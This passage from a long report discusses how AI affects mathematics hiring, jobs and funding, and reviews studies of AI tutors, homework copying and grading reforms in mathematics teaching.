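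Guo's rule has a serious drawback for students. If Ruth had spent a year proving the theorem without AI, she would get no more credit for the proof than if a model had done it overnight, although she would have learned far more. A student who starts a thesis in 2026 also can't know what standard tools will be able to reproduce in 2030, and might see four years of work subtracted. A committee could reduce this problem by judging the work against the tools available when it began. The rule works better for deciding what is new in a paper than for deciding whom to hire.

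Judging people by the questions they ask is also hard, because it may take ten years to find out whether a question was a good one, and a 27-year-old has not had time to ask many. Committees might end up rewarding whatever is fashionable among their own members.

Conversation seems the best of the three for hiring, because it tests the person rather than the paper, but it is slow. If 300 people apply for a post and two professors talk to each of them for half an hour, the professors spend 300 hours in total. These conversations may also favour confident speakers and people whose supervisors know the committee. A department could instead ask every applicant for a page on a question they care about and why they care about it, then talk at length with the best twenty. Applicants could have a model write the page, but they would have to answer questions at a blackboard themselves.

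### Jobs and money

Choosing candidates better does not create more posts. One survey respondent worries about an administrator who can either give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use or pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc. The AI use costs a twentieth as much and would appeal to someone who only counts papers. This comparison leaves out the postdoc's other work for the department, such as teaching and talking to students. Research-only posts are probably the most at risk.

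Another respondent finds it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians will rise, because the field will need more people to keep up with AI. Etingof and Gerovitch also give some reasons for hope. Mathematicians who leave academia have historically found good jobs, and AI safety could provide more. Donors have also endowed a noticeable share of mathematical posts, and universities generally cannot use that money for anything else. But endowments protect existing chairs better than they create openings for newcomers.

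DeepTech reports that in mid-October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will pay for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and work on common rules, and will give recipients access to models. A commenter on Tao's blog objected that the sum would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs. If a postdoc costs $100,000 a year including overheads, it would cover 75 two-year posts, but most of the money is for other things. In November OpenAI also expanded free access to its models for academic researchers, aiming to reach up to 200,000 people. That could save money for students who now pay for their own subscriptions, though it doesn't make anyone's job more secure.

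The German Mathematical Society addressed young researchers directly in a statement of 13 November, also reported by DeepTech. It called on the whole community to create better conditions for them, since they face the most pressure from evaluation. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until the end of August, being first to prove a theorem had been the main standard for appointments and promotions. He wants more weight given to explaining clearly, building a community and opening up new directions.

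According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse*, American mathematics lost 200 doctoral places this year through cuts to graduate programmes. The essay appeared in June, before most of the year's big AI results, so those later results cannot have caused the cuts.

Enrolment in autumn 2026 is poor evidence about AI's effect, because most people who started an American doctorate then had applied the previous winter, months before a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The first candidates who know about the Riemann proof are applying now, and departments will decide on them in early 2027. Many of the postdocs and assistant professors who will start next autumn are also applying this winter. By the spring, researchers should be able to compare the numbers of applicants and posts with those of earlier years, but they will have to separate the effect of AI from that of the budget cuts.

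## Can an AI that solves mathematics problems also teach mathematics?

Most people who take a mathematics course never apply for a doctorate in the subject. In *AI can do the math for you* (2026), an article in the Star, Mark Arsenault asks whether AI can also teach these students to do mathematics themselves. He describes how an argument over when and how to use AI is unsettling American campuses, just as AI's results raise doubts about the future of the discipline.

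The professor of an introductory class at Caltech has stopped grading homework because everyone uses AI for it, according to ponder's *I went to a math class at Caltech*. Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians in October for *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, and the mathematicians disagreed about how far AI should go in research and teaching. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped explain the unit distance proof, wants people to use AI to understand more, rather than give up their knowledge and leave it stored in machines.

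*AI can be a helpful math tutor if used right* (Orlando, 2026) describes a survey in which 55 per cent of teachers valued AI's step-by-step explanations, but almost three in four feared that it would become a crutch. If the same teachers answered both questions, at least a quarter of them hold both views. The two views are consistent, because the same explanation can help one student understand a method and let another hand in the homework without thinking.

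### Better homework and weaker exams

Northern Illinois University, in *When homework isn’t proof of learning*, warns teachers of introductory courses that polished homework now often comes from students who do badly in quizzes and exams. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, measured something similar by comparing results from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They analysed word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, separately from graphing problems, which are harder to give to one.

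FutureEd reports that students' scores on word problems in supervised placement tests fell from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent, while their performance on graphing problems did not decline. When nobody was supervising, students answered more word problems correctly than before.

If the pandemic had damaged students' mathematics in general, the graphing results should have fallen too. Weaker reading might have affected only the word problems, but then the unsupervised scores should also have dropped. Students did better unsupervised and worse under supervision, which is hard to explain unless many of them were using AI.

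*Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a larger study of 26,000 Chinese students. Those who used AI homework tools had exam scores a fifth lower than those who didn't. The researchers, who work in Sweden and Hong Kong, think students may get a false sense of fluency because AI makes the tasks feel effortless. But students who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to AI, so the tools may have caused only part of the gap.

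### What a tutor has to find out

A student who says that 2/3 + 3/4 = 5/7 has probably added the tops (2 + 3) and the bottoms (3 + 4). The right answer is 17/12, because 2/3 is 8/12 and 3/4 is 9/12. A tutor who explains this gives the student the answer and a rule, but the student may still think that adding straight across is reasonable and do it again next week.

The tutor could instead ask, "How did you get 5/7?" The tutor can use the answer to decide what to do next, though the question itself teaches the student nothing about fractions. If a student says she added the tops and bottoms because there was a plus sign in the middle, the tutor could suggest trying the same method on 1/2 + 1/2. That gives 2/4, which would mean two halves make a half, so she can see for herself that something is wrong.

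Another student might have been thinking of basketball, where someone who makes two of three shots and then three of four has made five of seven. He has reasoned correctly about a different question, because the two fractions are shares of different totals. Teaching him the common-denominator rule would not correct his misunderstanding. A third student may know the rule but have been in a hurry. It may be enough to ask her whether 5/7 is more or less than 3/4, since it is slightly less, and adding 2/3 to a number cannot make it smaller.

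A model can solve the sum without knowing anything about the student, but to teach it, the model must know what the student was thinking, choose a hint that fits, and leave the rest of the work to the student. The training methods behind the year's proofs help much less with teaching. A program can check the answer 17/12 immediately, but nobody can tell whether a hint worked until the student tries another sum without help.

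Kim (2026), who taught for nine years, tried this sum on the tools that students in Brooklyn already have. *Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7* describes nine conversations, held on 27 and 28 September. Two used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in their ordinary settings, and both models simply gave the correct answer. In the other seven, Kim claimed the answer was 5/7. Those seven tested instructions to teach rather than answer, the learning modes built into both products, and Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. None of the tools asked how Kim had arrived at 5/7.

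Some of the responses were still good teaching. When Kim asked ChatGPT for one question at a time, it asked what must be true of the denominators before the numerators can be added. In one run, Gemini named the error and stated the rule in a single sentence. A minute later, given the same instructions, it noted that 5/7 is less than 1, although 3/4 alone is more than a half. But all these replies assumed that Kim had added the numerators together and the denominators together. Kim says that real students sometimes describe five steps nobody would have guessed, and a correction aimed at the usual mistake then doesn't address what they did.

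The evidence comes from nine conversations over one weekend, not a trial, and Kim stresses that the tools change from month to month. The missing question would also be easy to add to a tutor's instructions, though it would be harder to make the model respond well to all the strange answers it might get.

### Practising with a chatbot

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known experiment on whether AI can teach mathematics in 2025. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics, then took an exam without AI in the same session. During practice, some used only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. The rest had a version with guardrails, which were instructions that made it give hints and withhold the answer.

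| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | baseline | baseline |
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 127% more | about the same |

If a student with a textbook solved 20 practice problems and scored 60 in the exam, a student with the plain chatbot would have solved about 30 and scored 50, and a student with the guarded chatbot would have solved about 45 and scored 60. Judged by the practice results alone, both chatbots would have seemed a great success.

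GPT-4 made many more mistakes in mathematics than current models do. A better model would probably have raised the practice scores further, but it would also have let students finish the exercises without thinking more easily. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) links to this experiment as an example of students relying too heavily on a chatbot and not learning the material.

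The guardrails prevented the harm but did not improve exam results. This could mean that hints are no better than a textbook, or that students found ways to get most of the solution from a series of hints.

### The tutor that students ignored

Guardrails are of little use if students stop asking for help. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The students were at least one grade level behind and had an extra mathematics period each day. The researchers randomly assigned some to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available, while the others did the usual remedial work, often with other online programs.

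Students assigned to Khan Academy gained 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. Over a school year, that amounts to 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. For students who took part actively all year, the estimated gain is 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move the same student to roughly the 56th percentile.

Earlier studies had found similar gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Barshay (2026) concludes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor added nothing. That is the most likely reading, but the comparison is indirect because no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Differences between these students and those in the earlier studies could hide a small benefit from the tutor.

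According to usage records, 96 per cent of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Many students first tried to get Khanmigo to reveal the solution and largely gave up on it when it asked questions instead.

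Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, praised the study and said it matched what his organisation was seeing. The schools had used a 2023 version of the tutor, which students had to open in a separate tab. The current version appears automatically after a wrong answer and works through the problem with the student. If a student asks for help before trying, it offers little more than a hint and encouragement. Khan also plans to let a second attempt with the tutor's help count towards a required set of correct answers. This will probably increase use of the tutor, but students who want the credit could click through the conversation as mechanically as they clicked on the suggested prompts.

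### Human tutors and AI tutors

*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment on 1 December, reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. If students ignore an AI tutor, a person sitting with them may have an advantage. One tool in the study struggled to give high-quality feedback, according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026). The British government plans to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged students, but the researchers called the evidence for them "lacking".

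The weakness was in the feedback rather than the mathematics. This matters because the past year's progress would largely have solved the problem if it were mainly one of wrong answers.

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge ran another comparison with students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. They randomly assigned each student to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a web search with AI features turned off. The students spent two 20-minute periods on difficult problems. Both the AI and the human tutor gave hints but withheld answers.

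The researchers analysed answers from 149 students, about 50 for each kind of help. Xinhua's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026) reports that the AI tutor may have helped students keep up their effort but was worse than a teacher at helping them master the problems and at reducing stress. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging a student, or that machines offer a different kind of support.

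Forty minutes is too short to show much about a year of tutoring. In the University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), Ennion explains that a grant paid for "a human teacher" to provide the human help. If one person did all of it, the result partly reflects that teacher's skill. Ennion had finished collecting data by August 2025, so the AI tutor was at least 15 months old when the results came out.

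A trial in May and June 2025 had the opposite result. It involved 165 British students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. In each tutoring session, students were randomly assigned to chat with a human tutor, chat with LearnLM (a Google model adapted for teaching), or receive hints written in advance. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that LearnLM was as good as the human tutors at helping students correct their mistakes. On later, harder topics, students succeeded 66 per cent of the time after using LearnLM, 61 per cent after human tutoring and 56 per cent after the written hints.

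A five-point lead in such a small trial could be luck. Human supervisors also checked LearnLM's messages, approving 76.4 per cent with few or no changes and rewriting or rejecting the rest. A student using the model alone would have received those messages unedited.

Eedi, which has an interest in the result, offers a plausible explanation for LearnLM's success. The model had instructions to make students reflect on their reasoning, whereas the experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it as quickly as possible. One teacher said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time. The teachers were also working in a chat window, where they could not see the student's face or rough work, and having to type everything is a much bigger handicap for a human tutor than for a language model.

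### Two trials outside school mathematics

Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues tested an AI tutor built into courses at a large American public university, with 2,379 students and 30 instructors in several disciplines. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes their main finding that, among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and students who were the first in their family to attend university seem to have lost more.

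The researchers suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities, perhaps because students who could ask it questions saw less need for the course's own exercises and discussions. The trial involved only thirty instructors, so differences in how they taught or graded may have affected the estimate. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with tentative evidence from another study by one of the same researchers that a little AI-powered mathematics practice might help struggling middle-school students.

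In the other trial, Angel Chung of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues gave nearly 800 Taiwanese secondary-school students the same AI tutor for Python programming. Half of the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm picked each problem based on the student's answers, edits to the code and quality of conversation with the tutor.

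The second group did better in the final exam. The researchers equated the difference to six to nine months of schooling, a large gain for a five-month after-school course, though Chung conceded that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate." Because every student had an AI tutor, the trial cannot show that having one is better than having none. The Hechinger Report notes that students with personalised problems spent about an hour on each part of the course, twice as long as the others. They may have learned more because they practised more, though getting students to work for twice as long is itself an achievement.

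Chung also gave a good reason for not leaving the choice to students, who "usually don't know what they don't know". A student who is sure that 2/3 + 3/4 = 5/7 has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, but an algorithm given that answer could set 1/2 + 1/2 as the next problem.

### Why the results differ

Guardrails account for the difference between the two chatbots in Turkey. But Khanmigo also had guardrails, and most students in Tennessee responded by not using it. Students can avoid the effort of learning if a tutor gives them answers, but they may switch to another website if it refuses.

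Effort explains more of the results. In Taiwan, students worked longer and did better, while students at the American university took part less and got lower grades. In Tennessee, students hardly used the tutor, and their progress looked much the same as without it. None of these trials assigned effort at random, so the pattern across studies doesn't prove that effort caused the results.

The researchers also measured different things. Bastani's exam tested what students could do alone, but only straight after the practice. Ennion and McLellan measured how students did on problems with help available, which is closer to the practice column in the Turkish results. Success on the next topic on Eedi falls between these two measures. A test without AI some weeks later is the best measure of whether students have learned mathematics, but few trials include one.

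Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support claims about cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The reviewers still warn against applying the findings broadly to American schools. They included papers published up to June 2026, all of which predate the models that produced the autumn's proofs.

### Would a stronger model be a better tutor?

A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis will not add fractions more accurately than a model that already adds them correctly. It might be better at interpreting a student's confused explanation or choosing examples, but neither improvement helps a student who never uses the model.

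Long before ChatGPT, intelligent tutoring systems estimated what a student knew and picked the next problem, but they could not hold a natural conversation. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* cites a review of 50 studies which concluded that such systems could match the success of human tutoring. Many students did not want to use them, though. Language models might make the same method more appealing, and the Taiwanese trial combined the two.

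Dan Meyer, who works for the education company Amplify, thinks schools would do better to spend their time and money on what has already worked. He told Education Week (2026) that in effective tutoring programmes, students work with trusted members of their community, in person and several times a week, on material that matches their lessons. Software can manage the frequency and the material, but trust and physical presence are harder for it to provide. The Tennessee results suggest that both matter, because it is much easier to ignore a chat window than a person at the same table.

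But human tutors cost money, and many students don't have one. For them, the alternative to an AI tutor is a textbook or a search engine. The evidence for AI is better against those alternatives, though still mixed. LearnLM did better than written hints, and the Turkish chatbot with guardrails did about as well as a textbook.

A larger British trial will compare two versions of an AI tutor, only one of which will receive information about each student's past results and misconceptions, according to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026). Another group of students will have expert human tutors. All the students will take a standardised test before and after the tutoring. If students do better with the version that receives this information, earlier AI tutors probably fell short because they lacked it.

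### Why should anyone still learn mathematics?

A student can reasonably ask why they should do homework that a phone can do for them. Math Misery?'s *AI, Homework, and the Math Classroom* (2026) answers with the example of a calculator. Nobody works out the sine of 3.1π by hand, but the person pressing the buttons has to know why they want it and whether the calculator is set to radians or degrees. The answer is about −0.309 in radians and 0.169 in degrees, and the calculator computes both correctly but has no way to determine which one the user needs.

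A model is better than a calculator at inferring what someone means, so given the π, it would probably use radians. But it cannot help with a question that nobody asks. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20 per cent and later cuts the new price by 20 per cent. Someone who assumes the price is back where it started will see no reason to check, although it is now 4 per cent lower.

An, Baumer and colleagues, who teach college statistics and computer science, make a related argument in *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*. They find that AI helps experts more than it helps novices become experts, because people need a foundation of knowledge to judge what it produces. Students hold themselves back when they use AI to get answers instead of to refine their understanding. The need to judge AI's output is the most convincing practical reason to learn mathematics, but it does not justify everything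 in the syllabus. Schools already let students use calculators for powers such as 2 to the 0.58, and they could drop more hand calculation without making students worse at judging results.

Carnegie Mellon University's *A New Equation* (2026) presents the view of the mathematician Po-Shen Loh, who has spent his career arguing that mathematics is about learning how to think, not memorising formulas. Many mathematicians would agree. To persuade a reluctant student, the argument needs evidence that thinking learned in algebra carries over to other subjects, and a teacher of philosophy or programming could also claim that their subject teaches people how to think. Loh's view does explain well why copying an answer is useless, since the purpose of the exercise is to practise thinking.

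In Tes' *If AI solved one of maths’ hardest problems, why study maths?* (2026), Dan Abramson argues that mathematics is still worth studying after the Riemann proof because it remains an alluring quest for knowledge, a reason that doesn't depend on its usefulness. The school proof that n² + n + 41 is always odd is as satisfying to discover now as it was a year ago. This may not move a 15-year-old who has never enjoyed mathematics, but that student may have spent years on drills without ever seeing a proof. Abramson's argument is therefore also a reason to change what students do in class.

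### What to do about homework and exams

AI can make a grade that includes homework nearly meaningless. Suppose homework is worth 40 per cent and exams 60. A student who copies perfect homework from a chatbot and scores 40 in the exams gets 64 overall. A student who works alone and scores 70 for homework and 65 in the exams gets 67. From those grades, an employer or the teacher of the next course could hardly tell the two students apart.

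The Caltech professor's solution, to stop grading homework, removes the reward for copying but also a reward for doing the work. The Tennessee students mostly declined help when it was optional, and optional exercises would probably not be much more popular, at least outside a place as selective as Caltech. A teacher could keep an incentive to do the homework by starting each week with a five-minute paper quiz on one of the problems with the numbers changed.

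Taiyo Inoue, who teaches at university, reorganised his whole course. According to Deseret News' *How AI is changing higher education* (2026), his students watched the lectures online in spring 2026 and solved problems in class. He fears a "death spiral" for higher education if students let machines do their thinking and degrees lose their value. This format lets him watch students do the difficult part and ask how they got an answer such as 5/7. Students have to spend extra time at home, and some will skip the videos, but skipping a lecture probably does less harm than copying exercises for a semester.

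Banning AI is simpler but only works where students are supervised. Math Misery? predicts that school bans will not affect use at home, and notes that students could buy answers from websites and some tutoring services long before chatbots. AI has made such answers cheap enough for everyone.

Basing grades mainly on supervised exams solves the problem of copying but makes grades depend heavily on a few hours of work. Lew Ludwig of Denison University has moved to standards-based grading, in which students must show that they have mastered each skill on a list and can usually retry the ones they fail. Bruff reports in *AI-aware math teaching; also, the agents are coming* that AI tools made the change possible for Ludwig. The tools suit this kind of grading because retries require many versions of the same question, and a model can write them in moments.

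Chloe Lewis of the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire has her students disprove a statement and later evaluate a supposed proof of it by ChatGPT. A class could do this with the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Students who have found the counterexample at n = 40 know that the proof must contain a mistake, and have to read it line by line to find it. Current models are less likely to offer a proof of a false statement, so teachers may have to ask for a flawed one on purpose.
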